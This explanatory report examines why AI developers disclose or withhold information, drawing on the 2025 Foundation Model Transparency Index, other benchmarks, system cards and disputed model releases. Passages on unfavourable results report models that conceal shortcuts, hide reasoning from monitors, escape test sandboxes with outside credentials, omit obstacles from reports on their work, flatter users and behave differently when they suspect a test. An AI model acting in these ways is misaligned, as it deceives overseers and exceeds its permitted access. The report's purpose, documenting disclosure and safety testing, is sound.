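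The vendors worried most about competitors and public-records laws. One said that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that anyone, including a competitor, can request what a company tells a government agency. Another refused to describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Smaller companies without legal departments were especially cautious. The paper also cites earlier interview studies of people who write AI documentation, including one from 2022 by Jiyoo Chang and Christine Custis, which found similar fears about competition and legal exposure, as well as damage to reputation.

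The completed forms fit those worries. The researchers gave 16 of the 39 forms the top score for explaining what the product was for, and 22 the lowest score for describing training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Some answers were vague, such as "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet".

Some vendors also said they lacked the information. Many build on models such as GPT-4 and can't see the developer's training data records. An official who reads a blank answer can't easily tell such a vendor from one with something to hide, as in Dye's theory.

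Vendors disclosed mainly to sell. They described the form as a chance to stand out from competitors and be seen by more customers, and several thought openness would benefit them in a long relationship with a city. An official recalled that one vendor gave imperfect but useful answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. Not every buyer wanted technical detail, and one buyer said they cared only about whether the product solved the problem. Buyers like that don't penalise vendors for withholding information, so unravelling, in which each vendor's disclosure pressures others to disclose, never starts.

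These vendors had no more than 200 employees each, and most sold applications to cities. They feared public-records requests, which may be of little concern to OpenAI or Google. But large developers probably share the vendors' reluctance to reveal methods, since they have more valuable methods, and Anthropic also calls its training data proprietary.

### Predictions for each stage

If these explanations are right, they should leave different patterns at each stage of a model's life.

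| Explanation | Upstream | Release | Post-deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical customers | Companies that sell to businesses describe their data; consumer companies don't | Nearly every developer with good test results publishes them | Companies that sell to businesses report changes and failures |
| Cost of helping competitors or plaintiffs | Leading developers and those facing copyright suits say least | Scores are common, details of methods rare | Detailed usage figures are rare |
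| Doubt about what the company knows | Little effect, because developers know what they used | Developers with poor safety results leave them out, as if they had run no tests | Silence about misuse, especially where users run the model themselves |
| Difficulty of checking | Vague descriptions | More detail on anything that outsiders can test on the public model | Few figures, and little trust in them |
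| Heading off regulation | More detail while legislators debate training data | Safety frameworks appear before laws require them | Incident reports appear when officials start asking for them |
| Imitation | Silence spreads from the leading companies | Documents share a format but vary in substance | Almost nothing until a prominent company starts |

Several of these patterns overlap, but some comparisons can distinguish them. If cost explains missing training details, they should be missing at the strongest companies. If doubt explains them, they should be missing mainly at companies with something embarrassing to hide. Disclosure meant to prevent a law should stop growing or shrink once the threat has passed, but a format that companies copied from one another should survive.

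The clearest sign that a developer discloses at its own discretion would be if it kept publishing figures that are damaging to reveal, unflattering and of little interest to its customers, because none of the six explanations accounts for that.

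## How is disclosure measured, and how widely do developers differ?

Researchers measure disclosure by listing facts that a developer could publish and counting how many it has published. The main list is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues released its third and most recent edition in December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still counted only three editions in October 2026. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a separate yearly survey of AI, includes results from the transparency index (Help Net Security, *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, 2026). A transparency score in a 2026 publication may therefore describe models from early 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced.

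### What earns a point

Each of the index's 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question that comes with a definition, notes on what counts as an answer, and an example of a good one. Each answer earns one point or none, and a partial answer generally earns none. For example, Meta published the type of chip behind Llama 4 and the total hours of chip time, but not the number of chips, so it did not earn the point for hardware.

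Of the 34 upstream indicators, 20 cover data, nine cover computing (including energy and water), and the rest cover training methods, cost and how staff are organised. The 30 model indicators cover the model's basic properties, who can access it, its capabilities and risks, the safeguards against those risks, and the release itself. Most of these concern disclosure at release, though those on the changelog and the rules for retiring old versions concern later changes.

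Of the 36 downstream indicators, 19 concern a model in use. They cover how much people use it, who those people are, and how the company handles incidents and reports of flaws. Another 14 concern rules and safeguards that a company normally publishes at release, such as its usage policy, and three concern accountability inside the company, such as whistleblower protection. The division isn't exact, because the 14 include statistics on how often a company enforces its usage policy, which can only come from a model in use.

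For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, so changes in a company's score since 2023 are hard to interpret. They also made some questions stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

A company can also earn a point without giving the information if it says that it doesn't have a figure and names the party that does. It usually earns the point if a contract forbids disclosure, too. The first rule probably helped Writer, which earned all five points for usage data, and IBM, which earned four, because both told the researchers that they lacked important information about how customers use their models. No company in the index published detailed statistics on the amount of usage. Anthropic earned only three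 of the five usage points, although it had published an analysis of one million conversations.

### How Wan and colleagues collected and scored the answers

In April 2025 the researchers contacted 23 developers and asked each for a report answering all 100 questions about its flagship model. Seven (30%) agreed, compared with 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page of the university centre that houses the index. The researchers wrote reports for six more developers that they considered too important to leave out.

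The other ten are missing from the ranking, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, which declined to take part. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do.

The seven companies had four weeks to write their reports, and up to two more if they asked. For the other six, the researchers searched company websites, code repositories, model cards and technical papers. They also had an AI agent, built on Claude 4, search the same kinds of official sources. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. The researchers checked everything it found because some of it was irrelevant. If specialists who spend weeks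 on the task overlook this much published information, ordinary readers probably overlook more.

Two researchers then scored each of the 1,300 answers independently. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people answering at random, with the same share of yeses, would agree about 57% of the time, so the scorers seem to have understood the criteria similarly.

The researchers then sent all 13 companies their draft scores and gave them a week to reply. Many did, and the exchanges clarified, corrected or updated answers on an average of 18.9 indicators per company. This raised the average score by 9.71 points, from about 31 to 40.69, so almost a quarter of the final average depends on the correspondence. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points.

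### The scores

| Company | Model | Score out of 100 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Researchers |
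| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Researchers |

Some passages of the paper give older figures, 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta. The published average of 40.69 comes from the figures in the table.

Few of the companies scored near that average. The top three average 78, the next seven 36 and the bottom three 15. IBM missed only five points, two of which no other company earned. Those two were for measuring how much the training data overlaps with the test questions, and for publishing what outsiders would need to repeat the tests of the model's safeguards. IBM earned six points that no other company did.

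Developers with similar total scores can disclose quite different information. Google and Amazon are two points apart, but Google earned ten points that Amazon missed, and Amazon earned eight that Google missed.

### Where companies differ most

The standard deviation measures how far companies' scores typically lie from the average. The three domains have different numbers of indicators, so the last column of this table divides the standard deviation by the points available.

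| Domain | Points available | Lowest and highest score | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of available points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | 0 and 34 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 0.29 |
| Model | 30 | 5 and 28 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 0.21 |
| Downstream | 36 | 7 and 33 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 0.24 |

Companies disclose least about the upstream domain, where at least half of them earned six or fewer of the 34 points. They also differ most there, but much of that spread comes from IBM, which earned all 34. Without IBM, the shares in the last column would be about 0.20 for upstream, 0.16 for the model domain and 0.22 for downstream, so companies would differ about as much downstream as upstream.

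The downstream figure also changes if the indicators are grouped by stage, using the published scores for each topic. On the 19 indicators about a model in use, companies earned 33% of the points on average, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, about as wide as the upstream spread. On the 14 indicators about rules and safeguards, they earned 71% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. IBM and Writer each earned 17 of the 19 points about use. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI earned none of those points, but each earned between six and eight of the 14 for rules and safeguards.

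Companies are therefore most alike in what they publish around a release, when it is already normal to publish several documents. They differ most in what they disclose about what went into the model and what happened after release. Shared pressure alone can't explain differences this large, but the calculation can't show whether they come from voluntary choices or from incentives specific to each company.

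Thirteen companies are also too few to separate the possible causes statistically. IBM alone accounts for about 42% of the variance in total scores. The standard deviation of the totals is about 24 points with all 13 companies and about 11 without the top three. The top three all sell mainly to businesses and wrote their own reports, and none of them makes one of the best-known chatbots. Any of these traits could help explain their scores. Comparisons by type of company have the same problem because each group contains only a few firms.

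The 13 companies are not a random sample. The researchers chose prominent companies that had released a model in 2025, and left out universities and non-profit developers. If the companies that declined would have scored low, the true average for the industry is lower than 40.69, but nobody has scored them on the same questions.

### Companies that write their own reports score higher

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is that a company can include facts that it had never published, or that an outsider would struggle to find. For example, few companies would have a public organisation chart of the staff who work on a model, but a company can describe one in its report and earn the point.

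The pattern across domains supports this explanation. On 20 of the 34 upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. The same was true of five model indicators and eight downstream ones. Companies that left the report to the researchers earned about a quarter as many upstream points as the others, but more than half as many in the other two domains. Upstream facts are often internal records, so it makes sense that asking companies for them matters most. However, IBM and Writer both wrote their own reports, and they would have widened the gap even if the questionnaire had drawn nothing new from anyone else.

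Another possibility is that companies willing to fill in a long questionnaire are more open anyway. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as open weights or a changelog, where a report could not reveal anything new. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these points, and the others 3.5. Willingness therefore explains part of the gap. It may explain more than these averages suggest, because every company earned two of the six points, for the changelog and the terms of use. On the other four indicators the averages are 2.6 and 1.5, so the companies without their own reports earned 58% as many points as the others, compared with 46% on the whole index. Four indicators are too few to show reliably how much of the gap comes from willingness and how much from the report itself.

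Whether the reporting effect is a flaw depends on what the score is for. The score overstates how much customers could have found out about IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs without asking. But the effect is also evidence about why companies disclose, because no law requires a company to spend weeks answering a university's questionnaire. Anthropic did not write a report, though its staff discussed the draft at length with the researchers, and it still scored higher than four companies that did.

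### The researchers' ties

Wan and colleagues declare several connections to the companies and rules they study. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index and was first author of the California report on frontier AI policy, was also one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had finalised all scores by then, Klyman took no further part, and Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Percy Liang co-founded the AI company Together AI and consulted for Microsoft until 2023. Two other team members had worked or interned at Meta or Google. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, the company with the highest score.

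The paper states that the centre's partnerships did not affect the method or the scores. Stanford publishes each company's report, so a reader can check, for instance, that IBM gave a cost for its model. Any influence on the choice of indicators would be harder to notice, although outside researchers and an advisory board reviewed them.

Bommasani's work on the Code mainly affects how to read future editions. Wan and colleagues aligned the 2025 indicators with the EU's template for summaries of training data, and they expect the legal duty to raise scores. A developer could therefore gain points by completing the template as the law requires, so a high score alone is not evidence of voluntary disclosure.

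### Other measures

Researchers at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, built a benchmark to help German public authorities choose between language models, which provides an independent measure of disclosure. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) scores 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions. Twenty come from the documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice, and the last is whether the provider has signed the Code. Each answer earns zero, one or two points, so partial information counts, and the maximum score is 42.

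The team used only published sources (company websites, model cards and the developers' own papers), so no provider could raise its score by filling in a questionnaire. Two team members scored the answers, and an AI agent scored them as a check. The agent disagreed with the people in 27.4% of cases, and a team member then reviewed those cases.

Scores ran from 18 to 38 and averaged 26.9, or 64% of the maximum. The average is higher than in the transparency index largely because several questions are easy, such as those about a model's version and release date. Models earned 97% of the points for architecture and basic properties, but only 48% for training and data and 11.5% for computing and energy. The transparency index found a similar pattern using different questions and a different method, with companies averaging 26% on computing and 15% on the properties of their data.

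The two measures differ much more on how widely developers vary. Among the 27 models from large commercial companies, the standard deviation was 3.0 points, or 7% of the maximum. Among the 12 from smaller providers, it was 5.7 points, or 14%. In the index, it was about 24% of the maximum across the 13 companies.

Part of the reason is that Dalerci and colleagues covered different developers. Their sample leaves out IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which scored highest in the index, and Midjourney and xAI, which scored lowest. They also scored models, whereas the index scores companies. Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI account for 18 of the 39 models, and models from one company often have similar documentation, which makes the scores look more uniform. Some smaller providers adapt other developers' models and do not repeat the original documentation, which widens the spread of scores in that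 group.

Still, the index also shows large companies scoring within a narrow range. Wan and colleagues scored five of the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and all five earned between 31 and 46 points. The large differences are between those companies and a few unusual developers, such as IBM in the index and Swiss AI in the German benchmark. Swiss AI designed its Apertus models with the AI Act in mind, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored highest in that benchmark, with 38.

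A company's position also depends on which of its models the researchers examine. Wan and colleagues scored OpenAI on o3, a closed-weight model, and gave it no more than three of the 34 upstream points. Dalerci and colleagues gave OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models 31 out of 42, which tied them for third place. Some of the difference comes from the studies' different questions, but OpenAI also discloses more about the models people can download, including their size.

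Developers' rankings can also change with the choice of questions. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores nine providers on what they disclose after deployment. It ranks OpenAI first, with 23 points (62% of the maximum), and Meta last, with eight. OpenAI came seventh in the transparency index, which covers a model's whole life cycle.

A developer's score on the same questions can change from one model to the next. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied 24 of the index's indicators to 41 releases from 17 families of language models, counting only information about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Scores averaged 8.9 out of 24 and ranged from 1 to 18. Between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell in 11 of 24 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over several releases, while the score for Meta's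 Llama fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8.

A score can also stay the same while the individual points change. Two successive versions of OLMo, a family of fully open models, both scored 17, but the later one gained three points and lost three others. Islam and Zaman used ChatGPT for the first round of scoring, then one of them checked every entry and the other checked them again. Because the second check started from existing scores, they could not calculate how often two independent scorers would agree.

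Their results give some idea of how much the choice of flagship matters. Mistral is well known for its open-weight models, but it scored only 18 in the transparency index, which assessed a closed one. Its open models did little better on pretraining, where Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B each earned one point out of 24 and the later Ministral 3 earned three.

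## What do developers publish when they release a model?

Companies are most alike in what they publish around a release. To show which items have become normal, the table gives the number of companies, out of 13, that earned the point for each in the 2025 index.

| Item | Companies |
|---|---|
| Terms of use, changelog, rules on who may use the model and rules on what for | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
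| List of the risks the company considered | 9 |
| List of safeguards added in training | 8 |
| Measures against theft of the model's weights | 8 |
| Names of the outside parties hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at launch | 4 |
| Results on how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
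| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

More companies described risks and safeguards than published evidence about them. Nine companies listed risks, but only four published what their risk tests had found. Eight listed safeguards, and three gave figures on whether the safeguards worked.

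A model trained on much of the web may have seen a test question along with its answer, so without a figure for the overlap between training and test data, a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from memory. Secrecy about training data can't be the whole reason for the omission, because IBM disclosed everything the index asked about its data and still did not report the overlap. Measuring it may take a lot of work, and the result could make good scores look worse.

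### Why capability scores are common and risk results rare

Wan and colleagues suggest that developers publish good test scores as marketing, because investors, journalists and customers use them to decide which models are best. In its November 2026 launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. It also claimed more than double Fable's pass rate on a set of legal assignments. Midjourney, whose customers can judge its pictures for themselves, was the only company in the index without published capability results.

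Risk results don't help sales in the same way, and they may help people who sue. A customer harmed by a model could point to a published test as proof that the company knew about the danger.

This explains why risk results are rarer than capability scores, but not which companies publish them. OpenAI published risk results in 2025 and Mistral did not, even though OpenAI has far more consumer users who might sue. Risk results don't always hurt a company either, since OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability also advertised the model. Fear of liability probably puts pressure on every developer, but something else must have outweighed it at the four companies that published risk results.

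### How the system card became customary

In its 2024 report on responsible AI, Google describes the model card as a "nutrition label" that its own teams adopted first and the rest of the industry later. The idea spread partly through Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models whose weights anyone can download. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face built model cards into its site after some of the people behind the original proposal had moved there. Each card is a text file that accompanies the model.

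Documentation also spread through the companies with the most capable models. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and its main competitors later began publishing similar documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats "system card" as the common label for the reports these companies write about their latest releases.

The contents of model cards have changed over time. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a commentary from May 2025, says cards were originally supposed to cover architecture, training data, limitations and performance. By the time it appeared, the cards for leading closed models mostly covered safety testing, which the commentary attributes to competition. The original format never guaranteed details of the data, but competition is consistent with what companies kept and dropped, because a developer can describe its safety tests without telling competitors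 how it built the model.

The custom is much weaker outside language models. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators, looking for tests related to children, explicit content and child sexual abuse material. Only OpenAI's cards for its Sora video models had sections on child safety. Midjourney, Pika, Luma and xAI's Grok Imagine had no public card, although xAI publishes cards for its Grok language models. A missing card doesn't prove that a company has no safeguards.

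### Three disputed releases in 2025

In 2025 three companies released major models without the usual document, and the arguments that followed show what outsiders had come to expect.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". A week later Google had still published neither. Writing on 17 April, about three weeks after the launch, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the card Google eventually published was six pages long. An expert on AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google said the charge that it had broken its public commitments was "inaccurate", but the campaign group PauseAI later repeated the charge in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

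In a later version of the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google renamed the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" to distinguish it from an update in May. A company that labels a public launch experimental can argue that a full report isn't due yet. By September, civil society groups were worried about Google's "novel way to release new models", according to *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025).

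OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and so didn't need one. However, OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, which did have a card. These two positions are consistent only if cards are meant to report new dangers. A customer choosing between the two models would have wanted the same information about both.

xAI released Grok 4 in July. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, said at the time that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. It contains test results, safeguards and a section on training. It also notes that the tested versions were available to customers in the EU, where the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had begun on 2 August. xAI had signed part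 of the EU's Code of Practice, so the law may have had something to do with the card, though the dates alone can't prove it. The next card came faster. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated 19 September, the day that model came out, and reports tests on a nearly final version.

Google and OpenAI disputed whether the custom applied to a particular model at a particular time, not the custom itself. No rule could settle the dispute because nobody had defined "release" or "frontier model" for this purpose. California's SB 53 has since set a definition and a deadline, but only for the most powerful models.

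### Cards in 2026

By autumn 2026, all the leading American developers and some Chinese ones were publishing model cards. The last column of the table comes from *Model Cards*, an incomplete index kept by the research group Free Systems. The other columns show how the same companies did in the 2025 transparency index.

| Developer | Model in the 2025 index | Risk results at launch | Named outside risk testers | Latest card in the Free Systems index |
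|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Yes | Yes | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Yes | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | No | Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | No | No | Muse Spark 1.3, September 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | No | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | No | No | DeepSeek V4-Pro, August 2026 |

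A model card may not include risk results. *AI Transparency Atlas* found that Meta's documentation for Llama 4 emphasised critical risks, but Meta did not earn the index's point for publishing risk-test results at launch. SemiAnalysis's review of Chinese releases suggests that Chinese developers' cards often lack safety results too.

The documents vary widely in length. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and a pseudonymous co-author (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Anthropic's were the longest on average, and OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, was about 28,000 words. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 pages, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In August 2026, Grok 4.6 became the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

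Page counts can mislead because Google divides its material among several documents. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon has 14 pages, but a separate safety and security report has 217, according to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the previous model's card for known limitations, acceptable use and the approach to testing. Google published its assessment of severe risks from that previous model separately, in the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. The model cards alone therefore understate how much Google discloses, though few customers are likely to track down all the documents.

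Timing is harder to compare because companies now release their strongest models in steps. Google introduced Argon on 30 September 2026, at first only to vetted cybersecurity defenders, The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind's list of *Model cards* gives 13 October as the date Google published or last updated Argon's card. Whether a card first published that day would be late depends on whether "release" means access for the first outside user or for the general public. Developers also revise cards after publishing them. Two days after publishing its card for Fable 5, Anthropic posted a list of corrections, including fixes to charts that had named the wrong model and to a setting it had misreported for one test.

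Outside testing has become a normal part of the most detailed cards. The UK government's AI Security Institute, the evaluator METR and a third organisation, Frontier Design, tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its November 2026 release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). For GPT-5, OpenAI reported attack testing by several outside organisations. Hersey noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all gave American and British government testers access to their models, although no rule required it. Google still earned no point for naming the outside parties it hired, so the index can miss outside testing that a company arranges but does not describe.

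More detail lets outsiders dispute a company's conclusions. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic described a test in which teams used the model on demanding research tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have crossed the threshold. He rejected Anthropic's separate conclusion about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had just estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, although for a newer internal model.

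Even long cards from different companies are hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that some focus on capability scores and others on safety or deployment decisions, and that companies often use different versions of the same test or give their models different tools. Mowshowitz found that Google compared Argon sometimes with one older Gemini model and sometimes with another, so that Argon always came out ahead.

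### Unfavourable results

Some system cards include unfavorable results that a marketing department would presumably leave out. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reports many benchmark wins, but the models' system card also reports several setbacks, which Mowshowitz lists in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. They had also become less resistant to users who try to talk a model out of its rules, so OpenAI changed the models' safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at hiding things from a monitor that reads its reasoning.

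Other unfavourable figures do a developer less harm than they seem to, because they describe older models and make the new one look safer. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement is less reassuring, however, because Anthropic also reported that the new models suspected a test more often than any of its other recent models, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

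*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published on 13 October 2026, describes a training mistake in detail. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. The model learned not to mention the shortcuts it took. It openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, which might have looked like progress, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

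The account reveals a training error by Google that few customers would have asked about, so it comes close to being a disclosure that ordinary incentives don't explain. But Google presented the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning, so the account also supports its usual policy. The disclosure caused Google some embarrassment but revealed nothing that would help a competitor build a better model.

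Companies occasionally explain why they have not released a model. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its instructions, asking for permission and reporting what it had done. No law required OpenAI to give this explanation, which revealed defects in an unreleased model but also presented the company as careful.

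### The 500 most popular open models

Model cards on Hugging Face give a wider view of ordinary practice than those from OpenAI or Google alone. Chae and colleagues analysed the 500 most downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card of some kind, 85% had an explicit licence and 75.2% had some safety information. Only 106 (21.2%) had a usage policy.

That last figure seems to contradict the 2025 index, where every company had a policy. They differ partly because the index scores companies and accepts a policy from anywhere on their websites, whereas Chae and colleagues counted a policy only if the model card or licence mentioned it. Alibaba has a policy for its Qwen models, but their cards don't mention it. Qwen accounts for 19.2% of the sample, so counting that policy would raise the share of models with one to about 40%, which still leaves most without.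 Many developers release their models under standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use and leave little room for a list of forbidden ones.

To measure how much each card discloses about safety, the researchers searched for keywords from a list of AI risks by NIST, the American standards agency. Terms related to information security appeared in the cards of 288 models, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terms in 256, and terms related to harmful bias in 183. Cards by the same developer tended to be similar. Those for Meta and Google models had many safety terms, while those for Qwen models had few. A model's downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords (R² < 0.01).

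Chae and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends on "arbitrary developer-level choices" rather than demand. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, partly because counting keywords is a crude way to measure disclosure. A warning that a model "may generate harmful content" adds to the count, even if the card doesn't include how often this happens or who checked. Longer cards also usually contain more keywords. A developer that puts its safety results in a separate report, as Google did for Argon, could score poorly for a card that links to 217 pages of evidence. It is also hard to believe that the developers of half of these models tested them for help with weapons.

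The finding on popularity is also limited because all 500 models are among the most downloaded of the hundreds of thousands on the website, so the study can't show whether popular models have better cards than obscure ones. Cards clearly vary by developer, but developers differ in more than their preferences. Meta and Google have large legal departments and are frequent targets of regulators and lawsuits, so their cards might contain more safety language even if nobody there cared more about openness. Companies also reuse text from one card to the next, which would make their cards similar without any new decision about what to disclose.

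Some gaps are not deliberate. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. The publishers blamed incomplete documentation partly on technical complexity and lack of time, so a blank section in a small developer's model card may mean only that nobody had time to write it. Users compensated by testing models themselves and checking other websites. Only about 7% of invited publishers took part, and most release no more than five models a year, so their reasons may not apply to a company with billions in revenue.

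### Published rules for model behaviour

A few developers also publish a behaviour specification, a document that describes how a model should respond to users. It differs from a usage policy, which restricts the user. Ahmed and colleagues looked for such documents at leading developers in 2025 and found three that qualified:

- OpenAI's Model Spec, from which they took 46 testable statements
- Anthropic's constitution, the set of principles it uses to train Claude, with 49
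- Google's rules for Sparrow, with 23

They also tested models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but had no comparable document from those companies to test them against.

The transparency index uses a broader measure. It gives companies one point each for disclosing a model's permitted and forbidden behaviours, the intended style of its answers, the default instructions it receives before a conversation, and its intermediate reasoning. Companies earned 67% of these points on average. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM earned all four, and Mistral earned none. DeepSeek earned three without publishing a full specification.

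Neither California nor the EU requires developers to publish a specification of how their models should behave, and most don't. Publishing one is useful to a company because businesses that build on its model can learn what to expect, and the company can answer complaints about a refusal by pointing to a rule. OpenAI's specification, for example, asked for refusals of about one sentence, without lecturing the user. The company's models mostly followed that rule, while Anthropic's often gave longer explanations.

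But a specification also gives critics a definite standard to test a model against. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users, which OpenAI's own specification told it not to do. OpenAI blamed how it had weighted different kinds of feedback in training, but according to Ahmed and colleagues, it disclosed more about how it tests behaviour only much later. A company with no published rules would still have faced complaints about the flattery, but nobody could have shown that it had violated a public commitment.

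## Why do a few developers describe their training data and computing while most do not?

Even the longest release documents contain little about how the developer built the model. The upstream scores in the 2025 index cover six topics and ranged from all 34 points for IBM to none for Midjourney and Mistral. The table gives each company's points on the three largest topics, converted from the percentages that Wan and colleagues published.

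| Company | How it acquired data (12 points) | Properties of the data (5 points) | Computing (9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Google | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 0 |
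| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 31% | 15% | 26% |

Most of the points on data acquisition are for naming the five largest sources of each kind of data, such as public datasets, licensed data, work by people and output from other models. Others cover what a company paid for licences and how it treated the people who wrote or labelled data. Only IBM named its licensed sources, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Confidential contracts can't fully explain why other companies didn't, because a company usually earns the point if it says a contract forbids disclosure.

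The five properties are the data's size, languages, and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether someone else could reassemble it from the description. Eight companies disclosed none of these. AI21 Labs described in detail how it acquired its data but did not give the size, although a year earlier it had reported 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads).

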